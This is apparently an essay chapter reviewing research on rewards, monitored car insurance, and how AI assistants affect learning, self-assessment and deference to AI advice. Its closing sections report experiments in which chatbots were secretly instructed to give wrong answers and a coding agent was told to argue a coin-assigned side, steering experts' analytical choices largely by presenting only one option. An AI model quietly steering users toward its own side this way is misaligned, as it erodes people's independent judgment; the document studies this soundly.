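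In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from about 100 studies. In *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996), they maintained that rewards do harm only under narrow, easily avoided conditions. Deci, Koestner and Ryan replied in *Extrinsic rewards and intrinsic motivation in education* (2001) that the 1994 analysis was seriously flawed. When Cameron's group produced another analysis, Deci, Ryan and Koestner said in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (2001) that it seemed to contain the same types of errors.

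The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Cameron's group came to accept that a reward can reduce interest if the task is enjoyable and the reward is tangible, promised in advance and only loosely tied to how well people do. Neither side thinks that praise does harm, and people have little interest to lose in a task they find dull. They still disagree about rewards for reaching a standard, which Cameron's group considers harmless or even helpful. Fitness schemes use this kind of reward, but short laboratory experiments with puzzles are weak evidence about the effects of paying people to walk for a year. Timing may also matter. *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?* (2022) describes experiments by Woolley and colleagues in which a bonus paid straight after a task increased people's interest in it, compared with a delayed bonus or none.

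Accepting money for exercise therefore carries little risk for someone who finds the treadmill tedious, but more for someone who runs for pleasure. Vitality's British figures suggest that the watch appeals more to people who already enjoy exercise. They would also get a discount for runs they would have done anyway, which benefits them but does nothing for inactive people.

People may also overestimate how much they need a reward. In experiments reported in *People underestimate their capability to motivate themselves without performance-based extrinsic incentives* (2022), participants predicted that a task without performance-based payments would engage them less than it actually did. A member who has never exercised without points could make the same mistake and stay in a scheme she no longer needs.

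### Car insurance that monitors driving

Some car insurers offer discounts to drivers who agree to monitoring. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a large American insurer's programme with data on more than a million customers from 2012 to 2016. New customers could plug in a device that recorded mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking for up to six months. The device could beep at bad driving, and the insurer used the results to adjust later premiums. Drivers knew which behaviours counted but not how much each one affected the price.

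Jin and Vasserman compared the same drivers' accident claims during and after monitoring, because safer drivers were more likely to sign up and comparing them with other customers would have exaggerated the effect of monitoring. They used unmonitored customers' claims to adjust for general trends. Monitored drivers had 23% fewer claims in the monitored period than afterwards. Since the device was in the car for only part of that period, they estimate that full monitoring would cut claims by about 30%.

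The improvement ended when the monitoring did. Jin and Vasserman had no claims data from before these customers joined, so they could not check whether drivers returned to their old habits or became even less careful. They also could not separate the effect of the money from the effect of being watched. After monitoring ended, these drivers still had fewer accidents than people who had refused the device, so the rise in claims does not suggest that monitoring had made them reckless.

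Whether drivers agreed freely depends largely on how much money they lost by refusing. The insurer charged everyone the same basic price and took an average of 4.6% off the first premium for signing up, or about $29 on the average six-month premium of $632. Most people could afford to refuse, and only about 10% to 20% of new customers completed the programme. Those who did later got about 7% off on average, although some paid a surcharge. Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring, with its loss of privacy and extra effort, bothered the average driver as much as losing $93.

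Refusing monitoring could become much more expensive. Suppose four drivers cost an insurer $200, $400, $600 and $800 a year, and each pays $500. The insurer then offers monitoring and charges monitored drivers what they cost. The two safest drivers sign up. The other two cost an average of $700, so the insurer raises the unmonitored price to that amount. The $600 driver then signs up too, and the unmonitored price rises to $800. Monitoring is still voluntary, but the safest driver would now have to pay $800 instead of $200 to keep her driving private.

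Economists call this unravelling. Jin and Vasserman found that it had not happened, because many safe drivers disliked monitoring enough to stay out and because rival insurers offered cheap policies without it. Those conditions may not last. Monitoring made up less than 4% of the market in 2014, but by 2017 insurers with over 60% of the market offered it. Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Give Up Your Privacy to Save on Auto Insurance* reports that many American insurers offer discounts of up to 30% or 40%. At the average premium in Jin and Vasserman's study, 30% comes to about $380 a year. The states they studied also require drivers to have liability insurance, so someone who needs a car for work cannot avoid the choice by going uninsured.

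### When a reward becomes a lever

A reward supports autonomy most clearly when people use it to carry out their own plans. A man who takes the watch because he knows he will not feel like walking in November is doing much the same as the social media users who set limits on their apps. He has arranged to pay £12.50 for a lazy month, an amount small enough that he can still change his mind. The same payment works differently on someone who joined mainly for a cheap watch and now paces the kitchen at eleven at night to reach 160 points. The rules are the same in both cases, so only the members themselves can say which one describes them.

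How a company sets the target also matters. In BE ACTIVE, people chose their own. A target that rises each time a member meets it may help her improve, but it also lets the company decide when she has done enough, and a week with flu counts against her. On its *Incentives and physical activity* web page, Vitality now advertises "hyper-personalized" health advice from AI. A company could use better predictions to set targets that suit people's bodies and lives, but it could also use them to work out how little it needs to offer each person. Letting members choose the target, and paying a little for each active day instead of a lot at a threshold, would remove much of the pressure.

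How much someone loses by refusing a reward is probably the best guide to how much pressure it puts on them. Someone who turns down a free coffee loses almost nothing, while a family on a tight budget may have no realistic way to turn down $380 off insurance that the law requires. Calling the difference a discount does not change this if the insurer has raised the basic price to fund it, so a useful check is whether people who refuse pay more than they would if the scheme did not exist. Pressure on drivers can still be justified, because careless driving kills other people, who did not choose the risk. A Vitality member who does not exercise puts nobody else in danger, so the case for pressuring her is much weaker.

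The car insurer also gave drivers a trial period, which fitness schemes could copy. For about two months, it told drivers what discount they were likely to get and let them quit without penalty. After that, drivers who quit faced the maximum surcharge. More than a quarter of those who started did not finish, and nearly all of them left during the trial period. The drivers who stayed had at least tried being monitored and knew roughly what discount to expect before they committed themselves.

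## Felt and real ability among students, writers and programmers using AI

People who use an AI assistant can see right away when it improves an essay or program, but they learn how it has affected their own skill only when they work without it.

### Why good results can mislead

Success is the main source of perceived self-efficacy, or belief in one's own ability, and an AI assistant makes success easier to achieve and harder to interpret. Suppose a student can solve 4 out of 10 equations alone and could solve 6 after an hour of practice. She spends the hour with a chatbot instead and hands in 9 correct answers. If the chatbot did most of the work, she has practised little and can still solve only about 4 alone, but she may take the 9 as evidence of her own skill.

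The student is no worse than she was that morning, but she has missed an improvement, whereas the doctors and drivers lost skills they already had. It is therefore fair to compare her with someone who spent the same hour practising without AI.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI for help, then alone again. Their results with AI systematically overestimated how well they did in the last phase. In that phase, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, against 3.86 for those who had not. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. Anyone who judged themselves by their assisted results would have been too optimistic, but the experiment does not prove that people judge themselves this way. Participants in a trial in Turkey were asked how they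 judged themselves.

### The Turkish school trial

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues tested two chatbots on nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in the autumn of 2023. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had practised.

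The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another could also use GPT Base, a simple chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4, much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had detailed instructions not to give away solutions. The table shows average scores, with those of the two chatbot groups adjusted for earlier grades, teachers and other differences.

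| Group | Practice, with any AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor version | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 percentage points. The tutor version more than doubled practice scores but made no detectable difference to exam scores. In a simple comparison of the groups, which the researchers had registered in advance, the plain chatbot lowered exam scores by 3.5 points, or about 11%. Both estimates of the loss were statistically significant.

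After each exam, pupils rated how well they had done and how much they had learned. Those with the plain chatbot did worse than the textbook group but did not rate themselves significantly lower on either question. Those with the tutor version rated their exam performance higher than the textbook group did, although they had done no better.

Their mistake is understandable, because a loss of about a fifth of a standard deviation is hard for one person to detect. Pupils also rated their exam performance with options such as "average" and "above average", and the classmates they might have compared themselves with had used the same chatbot.

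Pupils in both chatbot groups said they would give up more exam time for AI help than the textbook group would, about 2 minutes more for those who had used the plain version and 4 for those who had used the tutor. This was reasonable, since the help raised scores while it was available, but their willingness to give up time is a poor guide to whether the practice had taught them anything.

### Why the tutor version did less harm

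The plain chatbot could have harmed learning by teaching pupils wrong methods or by sparing them the work. It was right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. If wrong methods were the main problem, pupils should have done especially badly on exam problems that resembled the practice problems where the chatbot tended to make logical errors, but the researchers found no evidence of this. During practice, the chatbot's arithmetic errors lowered pupils' scores about as much as its logical errors, even though teenagers who read a solution carefully should catch more of the arithmetic ones. Both results suggest that pupils were copying the chatbot's answers.

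Between half and two-thirds of pupils' opening messages to the plain chatbot on a problem just asked for the answer or repeated the question. Among pupils using the tutor version, the most common opening message by the fourth session was an attempted answer.

The tutor's instructions for one problem show how it discouraged copying. Pupils had to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. The instructions included the solution, 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0, and a mistake pupils might make, reading the slope as 2 instead of 2/3. GPT-4 had to ask for the pupil's work so far before helping, and was never to reveal the full answer. If the pupil had no work to show, it was to start by asking what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

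This version both gave the chatbot correct solutions and stopped it from showing them to pupils, so the trial cannot show exactly how much each change contributed. The evidence of copying suggests that withholding answers mattered more. If so, a more accurate chatbot that still gives pupils the answer would not solve the problem. The school also counted practice scores towards final grades, which gave pupils a good reason to get the answers by the quickest route. The harm happened by default, though this marking scheme may have encouraged it.

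It is less clear why the tutor group did so well in practice but gained nothing in the exam. Perhaps pupils who follow a series of good hints never have to decide what to try first, as they must in an exam.

### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, most of them professionals or freelancers, to learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half got a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions. Everyone could use web search and had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run. All the participants then took a quiz without AI.

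The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works and Shen did the research as a fellow. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, which is slightly less than those averages imply. The difference was largest on debugging (finding out why code fails). The AI group was not significantly faster on average, though all its members finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not.

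The errors programmers ran into during the tasks help explain the debugging result. The typical programmer without AI ran into three, and the typical AI user only one. Some of these errors appear only when someone has misunderstood how Trio works, so fixing them meant learning the ideas that the quiz covered. The work went more smoothly with the assistant, but its users got less of this practice, which was the most instructive part of the tasks.

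Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| What they did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
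| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The last three groups did about as well as people without AI. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores, so the benefit seems to come from thinking about the code rather than spending time on it. The people who only asked about concepts were nearly as fast as those who handed everything over to the AI, which suggests that learning need not take much extra time.

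But these groups are tiny. People also chose their own way of working, so the programmers who asked about concepts may have been better at learning new libraries anyway. The instructions and pay may also have affected the results, because Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as possible and paid a flat fee. Apart from the quiz, participants had little reason to learn, much as the Turkish pupils had reason to collect correct answers.

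Unlike those pupils, the programmers partly noticed what they had missed. The group without AI reported learning more, and some AI users wrote afterwards that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked. The AI group's shortfall, measured in standard deviations, was nearly four times as large as the pupils', which would have made it easier to notice.

A later study of programming students, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), supports the main finding. Students who used AI finished one task in about half the time but did worse on a later quiz about what they had retained. Immediately after the session, 48% of the AI users could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of those who worked without AI. By the time of the quiz, 41% of the AI users could not recall any line. Forgetting the exact wording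 does not matter much in itself, but someone who cannot remember a single line probably did not think hard about the code.

Over longer periods, the evidence is only correlational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except among users on the rosters of two elite competitions. The paper's explanation is that competitions that forbid AI admit people who use it to add to their practice and screen out those who use it as a substitute. That is plausible, but people who were losing interest in improving may also have started to rely on AI.

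### Experienced developers and the feeling of speed

People can also misjudge how much an assistant helps them while they are using it. The best-known evidence comes from an early 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks from open-source projects they worked on, and METR randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026), but the developers believed it had saved them around a fifth of their time, an error of about 40 percentage points.

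The trial is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do. From August 2025, METR repeated it with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. AI reduced working time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real gain was probably larger.

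The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

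This reluctance makes the withdrawal test difficult to carry out, because the people most likely to fail it decline to take part. The reluctance does not prove that they have lost any skill. One developer said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much work the old way, and compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. People who are used to taking an Uber can usually still walk, but some of these developers seem at least close to feeling unable to work without AI, which is also a form of dependence.

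The first trial still shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work. It is unknown whether today's developers misjudge by as much. Someone who feels faster with AI in late 2026 is much more likely to be right than someone who felt faster in early 2025, but the feeling is no better as evidence than it was then.

### Personalised help with an essay

None of the assistants described so far adjusted to the individual beyond replying to their messages. *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested one that did. Its 46 participants each read two newspaper articles with opposing views on a topic such as vaping or assisted suicide, and wrote an essay of 350 to 500 words taking a side. Everyone could highlight passages while reading and request AI suggestions while writing. For 24 randomly chosen participants, the AI based its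 suggestions only on the passages they had highlighted, and for the other 22 it used the full articles. Participants knew which version they had.

| Average | Suggestions from own highlights | Suggestions from full articles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text highlighted | 45% | 5% |
| Reading time | 9.5 min | 6.5 min |
| Edits while writing | 588 | 1,847 |
| Share of essay left as the AI wrote it | 92% | 71% |
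| Sense of autonomy (1–7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Sense of ownership (1–7) | 3.7 | 4.8 |

The personalised group read for longer and highlighted far more, but edited much less. Nearly all of what they handed in was the AI's wording, and they gave themselves less credit for the essay. Qin and colleagues conclude that highlighting had turned from a way of understanding the text into "feeding the AI".

The study's design probably exaggerates this change. The personalised AI could use only what its user had highlighted, so people had to highlight a lot to get good suggestions, while the others could get them without highlighting anything. The researchers did not measure what people understood, so the claim that the extra reading was superficial is an inference from how they wrote. People who highlighted more also edited more in the group with full articles, but in the personalised group they accepted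 more suggestions and felt less ownership.

It is also a limited kind of personalisation, because each person knowingly chose the passages and the system built no lasting model of that person. It is closer to customisation under the stricter definition used for social robots. Designers often give people control over an AI's inputs to preserve their autonomy, but here those with more control felt less autonomous. They may have made their choices while reading and then felt there was little left to decide.

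These writers were right to feel less like authors, since they had written less of the essay. But both groups had AI and nobody wrote an essay without it afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether personalised help made them worse writers. Another experiment, with 117 people, came closer to testing that. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), ChatGPT improved participants' essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned or could apply elsewhere. Those with ChatGPT also checked their own work less, which the researchers called "metacognitive laziness".

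### When people learn more with AI

Some trials have found that AI leaves people better able to work alone. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly allowed some of 211 students to use AI in a study session, then tested everyone under supervision without it. Students who had been allowed AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher. The session raised the scores of students without AI by 1.02 standard deviations, so access to AI increased learning by roughly a quarter. A smaller advantage remained a week later.

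Some students used AI in the first test against the rules, and those who had been allowed it earlier were more likely to do so. Excluding everyone who admitted this cuts the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. The advantage a week later is some evidence that cheating does not explain the whole gain.

The students mostly used AI to explain difficult ideas, and only 16% used it to draft their answers. The gains went mostly to those who asked for explanations, while those who had it generate text lost their advantage once they had to work alone. That fits what Shen and Tamkin saw, though again students chose how to use AI. In randomised trials with 1,222 people, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found that AI help improved immediate results but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The drop was largest among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

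Older studies also found benefits, or at least no harm. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), Pardos and Bhandari randomly assigned 274 people to receive maths hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though the two hint groups did not differ significantly. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had used an AI code generator later scored 66% when modifying code by hand, compared with 58% for those who had not. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that relying heavily on the generator had harmed the beginners.

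People seem to learn when they use AI to understand a task they then do themselves, and to learn less when AI does the task for them. So both "AI harms learning" and "AI helps learning" are too broad. The same chatbot can be used either way, and having it do the task usually takes less effort.

Felt ability follows a less tidy pattern. Three of the trials asked people about their learning and also tested them without AI:

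| AI users compared with people without AI | Tested ability | Own assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot, Turkish pupils (Bastani and colleagues) | Lower | No clear difference |
| Tutor version, Turkish pupils (Bastani and colleagues) | No clear difference | Higher for exam performance |
| Programmers learning Trio (Shen and Tamkin) | Lower | Lower |
| Students in a study session (Contractor and Reyes) | Higher | No clear difference |

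"Higher" appears only once in the last column, which suggests that AI does not generally inflate people's confidence. In two of the four comparisons, people's assessments of their ability stayed about the same while their actual ability fell in one and rose in the other. The more common problem may be that people cannot tell how an assistant has affected their skill, so some may also give up a helpful tool because they do not feel they are learning from it.

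### What surveys can show

Survey results are mixed. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Self-efficacy and Autonomy* (Gomes, 2025), a master's dissertation, found no significant link between how often people used AI and their scores on standard questionnaires about self-efficacy and autonomy. Shen and Tamkin cite other surveys that linked frequent use to weaker critical thinking and less confidence.

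AI use could still affect confidence even though Gomes found no link between the two. If people with little confidence turn to AI more often, and using it makes them more confident, the two tendencies could cancel out. The questionnaire Gomes used also measures confidence across all kinds of tasks and challenges, so it could miss a student who becomes far too sure of her algebra but otherwise feels no different. Still, the result counts against the idea that ordinary AI use is already causing a large and widespread loss of confidence.

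In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. Their median estimates were that they worked three times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. The distinction between speed and value is useful because people may spend the time they save on things that were hardly worth doing.

METR's survey cannot show whether respondents were right about how much AI helped them. Looking back, the typical respondent thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial, under way at the time, found that AI slowed experienced developers down. The trial studied different people and measured speed rather than value, so both findings could be right, but the contrast is a reason for caution. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.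 Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence, since people can name any figure when they do not have to pay it. METR suggests that a future survey should actually take AI away from some respondents for a month. Researchers could then also test what those respondents can do without AI and compare the results with what the respondents had expected.

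## How far people follow an AI adviser, and whether they notice

Following an AI assistant is safer if people can tell, at least roughly, when it is wrong. Researchers have tested whether they can by making assistants give wrong answers and counting how many people accepted them.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think at first that the ball costs 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20, but it costs 5 cents.

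In the first experiment, 359 people solved the problems in a laboratory. A randomly chosen third worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked, and they entered their own final answers. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to a random selection of problems and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation.

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the problems. They gave its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong.

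| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. Participants without a chatbot got 54% of the problems wrong, presumably often by giving those same answers. The drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure. People asked for advice on only about half of the problems, and advice they never saw can hardly have affected them, so the wrong advice probably lowered accuracy by around 27 percentage points on the problems where they did ask, or about one correct answer lost for every four requests.

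Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers by 12 points, from 65% to 77%. Some increase was justified, because with the chatbot right about half of the time, people's overall accuracy was about 51%, 5 points higher than without it. But confidence rose more than accuracy did, and people who happened to get more wrong advice were not clearly less confident than the others.

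Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces their own reasoning. They contrast it with using a calculator, where the person still directs the reasoning and hands over only one step. The experiment recorded people's answers but not their thoughts, so its results can't show whether someone surrendered or read the explanation, tried to check it and made a mistake. The idea is close to Simon's docility, and Shaw and Nave accept, as Simon did of docility, that surrender can be the best policy.

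Participants who said they trusted AI consulted the chatbot more and followed its wrong answers more often, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed its wrong answers less often. Participants who enjoy hard thinking consulted it less, but when they did, they were not clearly less likely to accept its answers.

Two more experiments brought the total to 1,372 people. One added time pressure, and the other paid participants for each correct answer and gave them feedback after every problem, so those the chatbot had misled could find out immediately. Payment and feedback changed how well people did overall, and Shaw and Nave think they may partly reduce surrender, but wrong advice still lowered accuracy in both experiments.

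### When people stop answering "I don't know"

A person who doubts an adviser can decline to answer, even if they have no better answer of their own. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how often people do this. Their five experiments with 3,132 people used six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* or the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They chose details that few websites mention, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all of the questions wrong.

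Participants in Study 1a could send each question to the model. In Studies 1b, 2 and 3, they could click to see an answer the model had given earlier. In Study 4, the answer appeared without a click, as AI summaries now appear above search results. Some participants in the last three studies also gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

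| Study | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
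| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

"I don't know" answers almost disappeared in every version. Only Study 2 measured confidence. Without money at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it. With money at stake, the averages were 38 and 74.

When no money was at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% across the three studies that recorded it, which is more surprising than the fall in "I don't know" answers. If people had turned to the AI only when they had no idea, they would have replaced "I don't know" with errors and still got the same number right. Some people must therefore have given up answers that they knew or would have guessed correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that this differs from how people usually treat advice. In older research, people moved only about a third of the way from their own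 opinion towards an adviser's.

Paying for accuracy helped a little. In Study 3, where a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question, participants with money at stake asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without. They also got more answers right and admitted ignorance more often. But they still did badly under the payment rule, which made an answer worth giving only if it was more likely to be right than wrong. Based on the averages in the table, a participant with AI would have lost 36 cents over the six questions and one without AI about 3 cents, while someone who always answered "I don't know" would have lost nothing.

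Payment increased "I don't know" answers by similar amounts with and without access to AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect. They conclude that AI affects people's willingness to admit ignorance, not their capacity to do so. That seems plausible, though nobody knows whether larger payments would close the rest of the gap.

They also argue that following the advice cannot count as sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. This goes too far, because whether it is sensible to trust an adviser depends on what a person knows, and participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions to make the model fail. Marcoccia and colleagues themselves found that stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, frequently got all but the hardest question right, so someone used to such a model had decent grounds for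 expecting it to get the turtle's colour right. Participants lacked the more specific knowledge that language models are least reliable about details that few people have written down.

### Why deliberately wrong advice cannot show the net effect

How much AI advice helps or harms people overall depends on how often it is right, and in these experiments the researchers decided that. Shaw and Nave's results show how much it matters. If the chatbot is right on a share *q* of the problems, and people follow it as readily as they did in the experiment, their expected accuracy is:

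31.5% × (1 − *q*) + 71.0% × *q*

When *q* is above about 0.36, this is higher than the 45.8% that people managed alone. A chatbot that was wrong half the time therefore still left people slightly better off, and current models solve such puzzles far more than half the time.

Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately set *q* close to zero, in effect, to separate people's readiness to follow AI from the benefits of following it. With a reliable assistant, some of the "I don't know" answers that disappeared would have become correct ones, which most people would consider an improvement. The researchers also note that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

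The experiments suggest that when a good assistant makes a rare mistake, many people will accept it and feel surer of it than they would have of their own guess. As assistants improve, they make fewer such mistakes, but people also have fewer chances to learn to recognise them.

### A coin flip inside a data analysis

People also ask assistants questions that have no single right answer. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial using Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code. Two of them work at Anthropic and the third was in its fellowship programme.

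The participants were 50 professional analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate a programme's effects from what would have happened anyway. They all passed a test of causal inference, and 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report. But they were new to farming, the subject of the task.

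A fictional farming cooperative offered its members an advisory service, and about 40% of them had signed up. The board would expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and would otherwise close it. The board had not defined productivity, so the analysts had to make four decisions before they could recommend anything:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
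| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | How much farms changed after enrolling, compared with the change at other farms | Enrolled farms against other farms, adjusted for known differences |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms only | All members |
| How to weight farms | Every farm equally | By how much each produces |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, but the choice could shift the estimate by several percentage points. In an invented example, the service raises productivity by 8% on small farms and 1% on large ones. Half of the farms are small, but the large ones grow 80% of the crop. The average gain is 4.5% if every farm counts equally and 2.4% if farms are weighted by production. The board would then expand the service or close it depending on which average the analyst chose.

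For each participant and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. A fifth coin flip did the same for the recommendation to expand or close. Participants did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for its assigned side, never to falsify data, and to change its view if the data clearly pointed the other way.

Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions. Without any influence, they would have agreed with it half of the time, because a coin had picked its side. Suppose that people always follow the agent in a share *f* of decisions, and in the rest choose for themselves and agree with it half of the time. Then:

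0.5 + 0.5*f* = 0.86, so *f* = 0.72

That matches the effect reported in the paper, where an option was 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. In effect, the coin determined nearly three-quarters of the analytical decisions. The two figures agree even if people have strong preferences of their own. For instance, if 70% of those who choose for themselves prefer equal weights, then 92% of participants pick equal weights when the agent favours them (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.7) and 20% when it does not (0.28 × 0.7), which is still a difference of 72 points.

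KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, mentions that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The effect of 72 points is far too large for a convenient choice of statistics to explain, though late registration would be a serious concern if the effect were small.

### How the agent got its way

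The agent could influence participants without tricking them. The researchers attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option". It rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the alternative, and in 39% of the decisions participants neither took a position nor asked about other options. The trial is therefore quite different from experiments that give an adviser hidden instructions to promote a worse option, such as the one covered in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026).

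Timing probably mattered as well. In 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency for the first number mentioned in a meeting to pull later estimates towards it, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974. Many participants may have had no opinion yet, in which case the agent supplied one without having to change their minds.

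But the agent also changed minds. Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them. Few switched when it agreed, a difference of 53 percentage points.

According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report, participants' research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably predict how far they followed the agent. With only 50 participants, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

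Other evidence on expertise is mixed. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. The experts among them more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, although they finished less of the task as a result. In an experiment on breast X-rays described in The Transmitter, however, the six most skilled of 50 professional readers became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid. Perhaps expertise helps people who choose to use it, but they are less likely to use it when a suggestion looks good.

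### The effect on the final recommendation

The agent had much less direct influence on the recommendation. Analysts were 17 points more likely to make a given recommendation if the agent favoured it, but this result was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), and the trial was too small to show that the true effect is zero. A weaker effect makes sense at this stage, because analysts who already had their own estimate and a threshold from the board were harder to sway. Herdağdelen and colleagues also checked whether the agent led people to recommend something that contradicted their own estimate. They found a difference of 23 points, which was also not significant (p = 0.110).

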